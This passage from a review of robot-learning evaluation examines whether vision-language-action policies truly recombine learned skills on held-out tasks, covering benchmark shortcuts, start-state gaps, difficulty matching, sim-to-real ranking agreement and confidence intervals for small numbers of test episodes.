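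### Replacing the plan, the timing and the policy

RoboCombine can narrow down the cause because it divides the work among three components. A language model turns the full instruction into a plan, which is an ordered list of known skills. A small network watches the camera images and gives a cue when the current skill seems finished. The policy receives one instruction at a time and moves the robot. The researchers can replace any component and leave the others alone:

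- Replacing the predicted plan with the correct one measures the cost of planning errors.
- Replacing the predicted cue with the simulator's own signal measures the cost of switching too early or too late.
- Replacing the policy, with the correct plan and cue in place, measures how much better execution would help.

The team ran 380 episodes for each version. Motus succeeded in 38 when it received the whole instruction at once, in 66 with the correct plan and the predicted cue, and in 75 with the correct plan and the correct cue. A task-by-task test of the last two results gave p ≈ 0.44, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. Breaking up the instruction helped, but roughly 80% of the episodes still failed even with the correct plan and cue. Under the same conditions, π0.5 succeeded in only six of 380 episodes.

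The researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to a *start-state gap*, meaning that the second skill starts from wherever the first one ended instead of from the standard pose in its demonstrations. To test this explanation, they further trained a π0.5 checkpoint, already trained on single skills, on demonstrations with more varied starts. They drew these starts from the late stages of successful single-skill demonstrations, where the arm and objects are in states similar to those at a switch between skills. This method, called Pose Robust Task Initialization (PRTI), uses no complete sequences as training data.

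One control varied the starting states at random, to check whether any kind of variety would be enough. The other returned the arm to its standard pose between skills but left the objects where they were. The counts below for the first skill follow from the paper's success and conversion rates.

| Version | First skill completed | Both completed in order | Second skill completed after the first |
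|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 133 of 380 | 10 of 380 | 7.5% |
| Random starting states | 128 of 380 | 16 of 380 | 12.5% |
| Arm reset between skills | 121 of 380 | 36 of 380 | 29.8% |
| PRTI | 173 of 380 | 69 of 380 | 39.9% |

Resetting the arm made the second skill succeed about four times as often without changing the policy or the objects, so the arm's position must cause many of the failures. PRTI did even better without a reset, while random variation helped little. These results are good evidence for the start-state gap, as is the finding that the second skill's success can depend on which skill came before it.

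The gap can't explain every failure, however, because the original policy failed the first skill in 247 of 380 episodes, before any switch took place. π0.5 succeeds on the same first skills about 80% of the time when they are tested separately, compared with 35% here. The extra objects in the scene may distract the policy, or the separate tests may have been easier in some other way. A useful control would be to run each skill alone in the combined scene, from its standard starting pose. Multiplying the two success rates would give a baseline that includes the effect of the scene.

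PRTI helped less on a real robot. Over 13 sequences of two to five skills, with five episodes each, average progress rose from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Progress was already high without PRTI, so the start-state gap probably matters less in that setting.

### What the robot did instead

Success rates also don't distinguish between dropping the right object and picking up the wrong one. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) separates these failures using a simulated picking task. An apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker lie on a table, and the instruction names the one to grasp. Each object appears in three of five small regions during training and in the other two in the held-out combinations. The robot has reached into every region during training, and the grasping movement is much the same for each instruction.

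The researchers fine-tuned SmolVLA and recorded three measures over 100 episodes:

| Measure | Demonstrated object and region pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the named object at the end | 44% | 0% |
| Grasps any object at some point | 57% | 31% |
| Gripper ends within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |

On the held-out pairs, the robot still grasped things, although less often, but it almost never went to the named object. The simplest explanation is that the policy learned where each object usually lies, moves to one of those places, and sometimes grasps whatever is there.

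On the demonstrated pairs, the policy always reached the named object, which could be in any of three regions, so it must have used both the instruction and the image. But it had not learned to connect an object's name with its appearance wherever the object lies. Yang and colleagues' cube-and-plate policies have a similar fault. CRAFT's large gains from the same recordings suggest that the right movements could be learned from them.

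Emukpere and colleagues also tested SmolVLA with a single object, which removed the need to choose. With objects placed anywhere on the table, it succeeded in 15% of episodes with one object and 2% with five. Choosing the object clearly adds difficulty, but the policy failed 85% of the time even without a choice, so in this harder setting it had not mastered picking up objects either. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help it with five objects.

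A broader way to detect wrong choices is to check whether the robot completed some other task. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, do this in a simulated kitchen-style benchmark. Every scene contains several objects and several places to put them, so the scene alone doesn't reveal the task. When the researchers gave π0.5 random instructions instead of the correct ones, its success rate fell sharply. For each episode, the simulator checks for the requested task and for a list of other tasks possible in the same scene. The *language following rate* is

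L = S / (S + D),

where S is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the requested task and D is the share in which it completes a different one. Episodes in which it completes neither don't count.

The benchmark has several sets of tasks, called suites. The in-distribution suite has 70 demonstrated tasks with new arrangements of objects. The composite suite has 20 new combinations of demonstrated subtasks. With 50 episodes per task, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of episodes on the in-distribution suite and 46.7% on the composite suite. Its language following rate was 87.6% on the first and 81.5% on the second. Working backwards from the formula gives the share of each outcome:

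| Outcome for π0.5 | In-distribution suite | Composite suite |
|---|---|---|
| Requested task completed | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Different task completed | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Neither completed | 28.3% | 42.7% |

Success fell by 16 points, but the share of episodes in which the robot completed a wrong task rose by less than two. In nearly all the additional failures, the robot completed no task. By contrast, in a suite with kinds of objects absent from the fine-tuning demonstrations, π0.5 completed a wrong task in about a third of episodes. Counting wrong tasks can therefore detect widespread confusion about objects, and it shows little such confusion in the composite suite.

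L can still miss some errors. A robot that reaches for the wrong object and drops it completes no task, so L leaves that episode out. Emukpere and colleagues' measure of where the gripper ends up would catch this error. People can also label the failures, as Wu and colleagues did for ATOM-Bench. They found that over 90% of failures across all tasks were poor execution of the movement, choice of the wrong object or running out of time. Such labels describe what went wrong in an episode, but not whether the policy would have failed in the same way on a familiar task.

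### Whether the new tasks are simply harder

A drop in success rate from demonstrated to held-out tasks measures the effect of novelty only if the two groups are otherwise equally difficult. The RoboCombine team trained a policy on single skills and some complete sequences, giving it the whole instruction at once. The policy succeeded in 40.0% of episodes on the demonstrated sequences, 15.0% on new sequences that partly overlapped with them and 4.4% on new sequences without overlap. The researchers conclude that the policy memorised sequences instead of learning to recombine skills, but the success rates could also have fallen because the new sequences were harder.

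The team's real-robot experiment can help check this because it includes a policy trained only on single skills, which receives one instruction at a time. All 13 sequences are new to this policy, so its results indicate how hard each group is. The table shows average progress, from 0 to 1, with five episodes per sequence.

| Group of sequences | Trained on complete sequences | Trained on single skills only |
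|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated to the first policy | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Partly overlapping | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| No overlap | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The sequences without overlap were the easiest for the policy trained on single skills, partly because they are shorter, but the policy trained on complete sequences almost always failed them. Greater difficulty can't explain those failures, so the conclusion about memorisation is well supported here. The comparison also shows that even the demonstrated sequences were far from solved.

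The two MESA suites are not matched in difficulty or length. Of the 20 composite tasks, 12 have a familiar structure with a new combination of object and place, such as putting an apple on a plate. The other eight are longer than anything in the demonstrations. Four require moving two objects, and four require opening a container, putting something in it and closing it again. Grouping Wilcox and colleagues' results for π0.5 by type of task changes the picture:

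| Type of task | Demonstrated tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Put one object somewhere | 71.0% (41 tasks) | 69.5% (8 tasks) |
| Open a container and put an object in | 54.1% (17 tasks) | 57.0% (4 tasks) |
| Put an object in a container and close it | 47.0% (12 tasks) | none |
| Open, put in and close | none | 33.0% (4 tasks) |
| Move two objects | none | 4.5% (4 tasks) |

For the two task types that appear in both suites, new combinations were about as easy as demonstrated tasks. The entire drop from 62.8% to 46.7% comes from the longer tasks. π0.5 can evidently pair familiar objects with new places in this benchmark, where the training tasks are varied and every scene is different, but it does much worse when the task's structure is new.

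π0.5 put the fish in the pan in 72% of episodes and the garlic in the pan in 78%. If the two successes were independent, it would complete the longer task of moving both in about 56% of episodes (0.72 × 0.78), but it never did in 50 attempts. Accumulated errors can't explain this. Every demonstration of moving an object ends after one object, so the policy may have learned to stop there, or it may be unable to continue from that position.

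The multiplied baseline can also be too low. On the demonstrated tasks with a box, π0.5 averaged 60% success when it had to open the box and put something in, and 54% when it had to put something in and close the box. Multiplying these rates gives 32%, but π0.5 succeeded in 44% of episodes when it had to open the box, put an apple in and close it. The product is too low because it counts the risk of dropping the object during placement twice, although the robot places the apple only once. A fair baseline would multiply success rates for steps that don't overlap.

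Researchers should also check that a failed task is possible under the test conditions. None of the six policies that Wilcox and colleagues tested on the single-arm robot ever put both the fish and the garlic in the pan. A time limit that is too short could cause this result. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model that controlled the benchmark's two-armed robot through tool calls without training on the benchmark, completed the corresponding task in two of ten episodes. The two-armed version is therefore possible, but the single-arm version would need its own check, such as having a human operator attempt the task within the same time limit.

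A matched control would pair each held-out task with a demonstrated one that has the same number of steps, amount of clutter and time limit, and similar objects and movements. Wilcox and colleagues do something similar in two of their other suites, where they repeat demonstrated tasks with the objects in a new part of the table or with new versions of the objects. Researchers can match combinations even more closely by dividing them into two groups, training one policy on each group with the same number of demonstrations, and testing both policies on all the combinations from the same initial states. Each task is then familiar to one policy and new to the other, so its difficulty cancels out.

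The same design can separate the effect of a new pairing from the effect of a new structure. If the demonstrations included moving two objects at once, but never the fish with the garlic, we could no longer explain a failure on that pair by saying the policy had seen only one-object tasks.

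## What a high score on held-out combinations shows

If a policy trained only on same-colour pairs puts the yellow cube on the green plate, it may have recombined two things it learned separately. But if the table holds only one cube and one plate, it could have succeeded while ignoring the instruction. The pair could also have appeared in its pretraining data, or its developers could have recorded demonstrations in almost the same arrangements as the test. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before treating a high score as evidence of recombination. The score is also more useful if it predicts how the policy performs elsewhere.

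### Solving the task without reading the instruction

A *shortcut* is a way of scoring well without the ability a test is meant to measure. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, searched for one by building a deliberately weak policy, which they call a probe. It has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in OpenVLA, and consists of a pretrained image encoder and a small network that outputs actions. It has no language encoder and no large-scale robot pretraining. Because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed list, the team numbered the tasks and gave the probe a learned vector for each number instead of the words.

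| LIBERO suite | Probe | OpenVLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The team trained one probe per suite and reported the best of several checkpoints. The final checkpoints scored somewhat lower, between 88.0% and 99.4%. A high LIBERO score is therefore not enough to show that a policy understands language or has general manipulation skill, though Jiang and colleagues add that a capable policy also scores high. The probe did much worse on benchmarks with more varied scenes. It reached 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of two-armed tasks where the best published result is 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, where the best is 79.2%.

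This shortcut can't work on held-out combinations, because a new pair would need a new task number and the probe would have no trained vector for it. But a policy doesn't need language to recombine parts. If the cube and the plate each had their own number, the probe could at least receive a request for any pair. The CompoSuite policies, which receive codes of this kind instead of language, did well on held-out tasks in the uniform split. Success on held-out combinations is therefore evidence that a policy can recombine parts, but not that it understands sentences.

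A policy can also infer the task from the scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model on LIBERO without any instructions. The model still succeeded in 90.2% of episodes on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, where each scene has only one task. On Goal, which has ten tasks in the same scene, it scored 9.8%, about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random and always completing it. The same model trained with instructions scored 97.4% on Goal. A policy therefore has to be told which of the ten tasks to do, but the probe's 98.8% shows that a number works as well as a sentence.

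Lian and colleagues explain the problem with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Here ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the camera view. The left side measures how strongly actions and instructions are linked once the view is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the view. If every scene in the demonstrations appears with only one task, the right side is zero, and a policy cannot learn from the demonstrations that instructions matter. With ten equally common tasks per scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

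The inequality also applies to each moment of an episode. In the diagonal cube-and-plate split, the uncertainty is 2 bits at the start but falls to zero once the gripper holds a cube, even though four plates are on the table. Putting more objects in a scene doesn't add uncertainty if the demonstrations always continue in the same way.

A policy learns to use the instruction when its training scenes each allow several tasks, and testing it in such scenes shows whether it does. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.6 tasks per scene in LIBERO and provides six per scene in its own training set.

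A blank instruction is an easy control to run. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction in *LIBERO-Plus*, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. If a policy did as well on held-out combinations with a blank instruction as with the real one, its score would be little evidence of recombination.

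### Using only part of the instruction

A policy may respond to some words and ignore others. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, fine-tuned six policies on demonstrations in which two factors always varied together, such as color and object when every star was blue and every cup was red. They then asked for a blue cup in a scene with only a blue star and a red cup. Neither object fits the request, so the robot's choice shows which factor the policy relies on.

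The team measures this preference with a *Factor Dominance Rate*, (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of episodes in which the policy follows each factor. For colour against type of object, π0.5 had a rate of 57.3%, which means it followed colour in about 79% of the episodes in which it followed either factor. The other five policies also followed colour more often, with rates from 17.5% to 42.1%.

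A poorly designed test of held-out combinations would not reveal this preference. If the instruction asks for a blue cup and nothing else on the table is blue, the policy can pick the right object by colour alone. The scene also needs a blue object that isn't a cup and a cup that isn't blue, so that the policy has to use both colour and object type.

Reliance on remembered locations is harder to detect. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

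The researchers then kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location used in the scene's original task. The three π models used the instruction, but mostly to retrieve a memorized location. They generally went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the actions directly or through the image, where it helps the model find the named object. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route, successful reaches to the moved object rose from 29 to 64 out of 200, counted under a stricter rule for what qualifies as a reach. Blocking the route through the image reduced them to zero. The model could therefore use what it saw, but remembered locations often overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference,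 and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. The remembered and actual locations were the same there, so you couldn't tell from a success which one the policy was using.

A policy could pass a test of held-out combinations by combining two memorised locations. In Yang and colleagues' cube-and-plate benchmark, the plates never move. After training with CRAFT, π0.5 may recognise the green plate by its colour, or it may carry the cube to the quarter of the table where the green plate always is. Either method would produce a new combination of cube and destination, but only the first would still work if someone rearranged the plates.

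### Whether the combination was new to the model

For a pretrained model, "held out" usually means absent from the fine-tuning demonstrations. Even the people who collected the pretraining data can find it difficult to check whether a task appears there too. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence writes that it can't definitively determine which tasks are "seen" or "unseen", because its dataset contains so many scenes and behaviours. For example, the company had recorded no robot demonstrations of loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in its recordings of people and in outside datasets. π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of episodes on seen tasks and in 60–80% on unseen ones. If some of the unseen tasks were partly familiar, novelty lowers the success rate by more than this difference.

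The company also trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short unseen tasks, although both had the same amount of data. Variety helps, perhaps because the model learns skills that are easier to recombine, or because varied data contain more near-copies of the test tasks. Removing only the recordings most similar to each test task would help distinguish these explanations.

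*RoboCasa365* (2026) has a clearer boundary between seen and unseen tasks. Of its 50 target tasks, 34 appear in the pretraining data and 16, all multi-step, do not. A model with pretraining alone succeeded on more than 40% of single-skill tasks but did very poorly on multi-step ones. When researchers fine-tuned on demonstrations of the target tasks, pretraining helped most on the 16 tasks it had not included. However, the model had trained on demonstrations of those 16 tasks by the final test, so they were no longer held-out combinations.

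Wilcox and colleagues compare π0 with PG-FM, which has the same architecture and starts from the same vision-language model but has no robot pretraining. They then train both models on the same MESA demonstrations.

| Success rate | PG-FM (no robot pretraining) | π0 (robot pretraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Single arm, demonstrated tasks | 30.7% | 43.1% |
| Single arm, new combinations | 17.7% | 27.5% |
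| Two arms, demonstrated tasks | 43.8% | 45.9% |
| Two arms, new combinations | 17.9% | 18.4% |

If π0 had learned the new combinations during pretraining, we would expect pretraining to help more on those than on the demonstrated tasks. On the single arm, the gain on the new combinations was smaller in percentage points (9.8 against 12.4) but larger in proportion (55% against 40%), so the comparison is inconclusive. On the two-armed robot, pretraining made little difference to either group of tasks, even though π0's pretraining data included a similar robot.

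*FlowEval* (2026) tries to measure familiarity directly. It uses demonstrations of a task setting to compute a score that estimates how well a pretrained model already supports the behaviour required there. As a control, the researchers scored new demonstrations from RoboCasa settings that had appeared in pretraining. The scores were similar to those for the demonstrations the model had trained on and different from those for demonstrations in unseen settings, which suggests that the score reflects more than memory of particular recordings. RoboCasa was the only public pretraining dataset with recordings suitable for this control. A similar score for individual pairs of objects and destinations would be useful, since a familiar kitchen can still contain an unfamiliar pair.

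Researchers can also choose combinations that go against the usual pattern in the data. Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Overlap with the training data can't easily explain success on such a task, because that data mostly shows the opposite. π0.7 did this much better than the company's earlier models. On another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it depended on a separate model that generated images of intermediate goals.

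### New samples of the same test

Developers can overfit to a public benchmark that stays the same for years. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between overfitting to the particular test cases and overfitting to the narrow range from which those cases come. To check for the first problem on LIBERO, they drew new initial states with the benchmark's own generator and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. The largest change in success rate was from 97.8% to 97.2%, so these policies had not simply overfit to LIBERO's fixed initial states.

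CALVIN gave a different result. In the most common version of this simulated benchmark, a policy trains at three tables and attempts chains of five instructions at a fourth. The score is the average number completed per chain. During training, blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same positions and orientations. The team drew new positions and orientations from the training range and left everything else unchanged.

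| Policy | Tasks completed, fixed blocks | Tasks completed, redrawn blocks | Chains with all five completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 of 5 | 3.14 of 5 | 709 → 459 of 1,000 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 of 5 | 2.50 of 5 | 431 → 296 of 1,000 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 of 5 | 1.87 of 5 | 209 → 145 of 1,000 |

Using new chains of instructions with the usual block positions changed the averages by at most 0.11, so the policies had adapted much more to the block positions than to the particular chains. The three policies stayed in the same order after the blocks moved, so the official test overstated how well they worked but ranked them correctly.

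Reversing an instruction can expose a similar weakness. In SimplerEnv, a benchmark that simulates real robot setups, the robot is told to put a green block on a yellow one. The usual training data contain 41 demonstrations of this order and 30 of the reverse. When Jiang and colleagues asked for yellow on green, CogACT fell from 60 to 28 successes in 288 episodes and InternVLA-M1 from 73 to 46. Two stronger policies, X-VLA and Dexbotic, showed no clear change. But when the blocks started on top of other blocks, X-VLA fell from 172 to 90 successes and Dexbotic from 129 to 79, even though the training data also contain examples of stacked blocks.

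These checks would also work on held-out combinations. After a high score on a new pair, researchers could redraw the positions of the cubes across the whole training range. A large drop in the score would suggest that the policy can perform the new pair only in a narrow set of arrangements.

### Training data recorded beside the test

Policies tested on SimplerEnv are usually trained on BridgeData V2, a set of real-world recordings, so a high score looks like evidence that a policy can transfer what it learned to a different setting. X-VLA, a 900-million-parameter policy trained on a broad mix of real and simulated data, succeeded in 92 of 96 episodes.

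SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data, however. Jiang and colleagues trained four policies of 22 million parameters each, one per task, on 120 scripted demonstrations from the same simulator. The demonstrations began from the 24 official starting arrangements for each task, with the objects shifted by up to 2.5 millimetres and turned by up to 15 degrees. Together the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes. The team's somewhat larger probe, trained instead on BridgeData V2 with the instructions in words, scored 0%.

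The researchers adjusted their script to score well on these starting arrangements, so 91 of 96 shows what is possible, not how well the policies would do in general. X-VLA may have reached its own score through real transfer, but the benchmark can't show whether it did. The team recommends that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require each paper to report how close its training data are to the test.

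The same rule should apply to held-out combinations. Otherwise, readers can't tell a policy that trained on the instructions for the test pairs, as CRAFT does, from one that didn't.

### The larger changes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two extensions of LIBERO test policies under larger changes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 nearly always failed with moved objects or a changed task. The main exception was π0.5 on the Goal suite, where it still succeeded in 38% of episodes with moved objects.

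The team also describes individual failures. One policy made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters, and reached for a bottle that was no longer there. Another policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do one after the other.

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tasks covering seven kinds of change, some of which lower scores much more than others. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the original tasks, 92.4% with new background textures, 59.7% with a different camera view and 37.2% with a different starting pose of the arm. π0's score fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

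Fei and colleagues then applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 episodes for each condition. Their measure of interaction is negative when two changes together reduce success more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Suppose a new camera view reduces success to 60% of its original level and a new arm pose reduces it to 40%. Multiplying gives 24%, so the measure is negative if success with both changes falls below 24% of the original level. They consistently found negative values. A policy that copes with each change separately may therefore fail when several occur at once, as they would in a new room.

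Jiang and colleagues object that these extensions take the policy outside its training distribution. A drop in score may then come from weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark, so their own tests stay within the training range. Results from LIBERO-Plus support the distinction. After the team fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Much of its difficulty with changed views evidently came from training data that showed too few of them.

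The objection matters less when a paper uses a LIBERO score to claim broad generalisation, because any failure outside the training distribution contradicts that claim, whatever the cause. A narrower claim about recombination could still be true, since a policy could put any familiar cube on any familiar plate and still fail because someone moved the camera.

Wilcox and colleagues also complain that extensions of LIBERO can't rank current robot models because all of them score near zero. This applies to much of LIBERO-PRO, but in LIBERO-Plus the released models' total scores range from 15.6% to 69.6%. The original LIBERO has the opposite problem, with scores so close to 100% that only about a fifth of claimed records are provably significant.

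### Agreement with results on real robots

A benchmark is more useful if the policies that do well on it also do well elsewhere. RoboArena is a crowdsourced platform where people compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which. It turns their preferences into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Wilcox and colleagues compare these ratings with average success on MESA. The last two columns of the table below, from the same study, give the results on new combinations alone. PG-Bin starts from the same vision-language model as PG-FM but represents actions differently.

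| Method | RoboArena Elo | MESA average, single arm | MESA average, two arms | New combinations, single arm | New combinations, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1594 | 52.0% | 48.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| π0-FAST | 1564 | 35.3% | 39.4% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| PG-FM | 1527 | 22.8% | 30.4% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| π0 | 1449 | 31.7% | 29.6% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| PG-Bin | 771 | not tested | 18.3% | not tested | 14.4% |

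The averages for the two-armed robot rank all five methods in the same order as RoboArena, which a random order would do once in 120 times. For the single arm, the order of π0 and PG-FM is reversed. With only four methods, a random order would match RoboArena at least this well one time in six.

Held-out combinations were no better as predictors than the demonstrated tasks. On both robots, the two sets of tasks ranked the policies in the same order, with π0 ahead of PG-FM, although the half-point difference between these two policies on the two-armed robot could easily be chance. The comparison therefore gives some support to MESA as a whole but no particular support to held-out combinations.

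The two evaluations also used different policies. RoboArena tested policies trained on real recordings, while the MESA scores come from the same architectures trained on simulated demonstrations from MESA. When Wilcox and colleagues ran the real-world policies in MESA, success rates were too low to rank them. The agreement suggests that some training methods work better than others in both settings, but it doesn't show that a particular policy's score in simulation predicts its performance on a real robot.

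Yang, Dagli and colleagues come closer to testing this in *RoboLab*. They ran policies trained on DROID, a large set of real-robot recordings, on 120 simulated tasks with ten episodes each. Four of the policies also had RoboArena ratings, and they ranked in the same order in simulation, with success rates of 28.0% for π0.5, 15.5% for π0-FAST, 5.0% for π0 and 3.4% for a policy based on PaliGemma. A random ordering of four policies would match exactly one time in 24. The sizes of the differences agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.68. As Wilcox and colleagues point out, DROID is also so large and varied that it is difficult to construct tasks guaranteed to be absent from it.

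*SC3-Eval* (2026) tests seven π0.5 checkpoints on a real robot and in a learned model that generates video of what would happen, using 36 or 37 matched starting states for each checkpoint. Four checkpoints clear a table in the usual way. The other three do the same job with the destinations swapped, which pairs objects and destinations in a new way but keeps the objects, workspace and form of the instructions the same. The matched tests allow real and simulated results to be compared for each checkpoint, though they cover only π0.5 and one kind of task.

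Jiang and colleagues describe an ideal test in which researchers train many policies on the same demonstrations and compare their ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on a representative set of real tasks. They consider it impractical, partly because nobody has agreed on such a set. The most direct evidence for held-out combinations comes from comparing two training methods, CRAFT and standard fine-tuning. CRAFT's large advantage on held-out cube-and-plate pairs in simulation carried over to a real table with similar objects. It is still unknown whether smaller differences would carry over, or whether the ranking would hold in an ordinary kitchen.

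## How much a small number of test episodes can establish

If one policy succeeds in 12 of 20 episodes and another in 14, the second may be better or merely luckier. Chance affects all the success rates discussed so far, since each comes from a count like these. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for one trained policy attempting one task.

### The standard error

Suppose a checkpoint attempts a task n times and succeeds k times. The simplest model treats each episode as the toss of a biased coin. The coin lands on success with an unknown probability p, which stays the same in every episode and doesn't depend on earlier tosses. The observed rate p̂ = k/n is an estimate of p. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, p̂ would scatter around p with a standard deviation of

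SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a policy's true success rate is p, the *standard error* (SE) of the success rate p̂ measured over n independent episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). Because p is unknown, the usual shortcut is to substitute p̂ for it and report p̂ ± 1.96 × SE as a 95% confidence interval. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the example of 10 successes in 20 episodes. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the interval is roughly 50% ± 22 points.

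The error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many. It is largest when the success rate is 50%. For the ten episodes per task in RoboLab, Yang and colleagues calculate a margin of about ±30 points near a success rate of 50% and ±19 points near 90%. With 100 episodes, the margins fall to about ±10 and ±6. The researchers therefore compare policies on averages over all 120 tasks and recommend at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks.

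The shortcut is unreliable when n is small or p is near 0 or 1, and tests on held-out combinations often have both problems. For 9 successes in 10 episodes, the margin of ±19 points gives an interval from 71% to 109%. For 0 in 10, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. If the true rate is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that all ten episodes fail and the interval misses the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore covers it only about 40% of the time.

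### Wilson intervals and Beta posteriors

The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem by computing the standard error from p instead of p̂. It contains every value of p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. Solving for the two endpoints gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The midpoint of the Wilson interval for k successes in n episodes is (k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84), almost as if the test had included two more successes and two more failures. This pulls the interval towards 50% and keeps it between 0% and 100%. When the observed rate is near 0% or 100%, the interval extends further towards 50% than away from it. In a real-robot test in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), one policy assembled a gear in 4 of 30 episodes, or 13.3%. The Wilson interval runs from 5.3%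 to 29.7%, which is 8 percentage points below the observed rate and 16 above it.

Ten trials have 11 possible results, and *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for each. Zero successes give 0% to 28%, five give 24% to 76%, and ten give 72% to 100%. The trials in that paper are whole training runs, but the arithmetic is the same. Some papers, such as *SHAPE* (2026), use the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. It guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so it is usually a little wider. Its upper limit for 0 of 10 is 31%.

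A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution for p instead of only the two endpoints of an interval. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. If every value was equally plausible, the distribution after k successes in n episodes, called the *posterior*, is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). Its density is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and its mean is (k + 1) / (n + 2). A reader who accepts the prior can use the posterior to make direct statements such as "p lies between 10% and 23% with 95% probability". The prior matters most when there are few episodes. After 0 successes in 10 episodes, the posterior mean is 8.3%, which may seem high to someone who expected the policy to fail. After 120 episodes, most reasonable priors give similar answers.

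Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend reporting a posterior over the success rate, and some laboratories now plot one. In *Memory Without Curation*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2026) run 50 or 100 simulated episodes per task and draw each success rate as a smooth shape that is widest at the most plausible values. Readers can see how much the plausible success rates of two policies overlap, which percentages alone don't show.

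### From 5 to 500 episodes

The table shows how precisely different numbers of episodes can establish a success rate. The middle column gives the Wilson interval when 60% of the episodes succeed. The last column gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate when none succeed.

| Episodes | 95% interval after 60% success | Upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% to 88% | 45% |
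| 10 | 31% to 83% | 26% |
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 14% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 56% to 64% | 0.6% |

Five episodes can distinguish a policy that nearly always works from one that nearly never does, but little else. With 20 episodes, the interval is still about 40 points wide. Only the sample size in the last row is large enough to support a claim that depends on a five-point difference from a fixed standard.

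These intervals account only for random variation between test episodes. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for 20 real-robot episodes per task and states that they do not account for differences between training runs or the effect of choosing the best of three checkpoints.

### When every episode fails

The limit after no successes has a simple derivation. A policy with success probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

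p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 0 of 10, the upper limit on the true rate is 26%, and after 0 of 120 it is 2.5%. The limit is one-sided because the only question is how high the true rate could be. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 of 10 ends slightly higher, at 28%.

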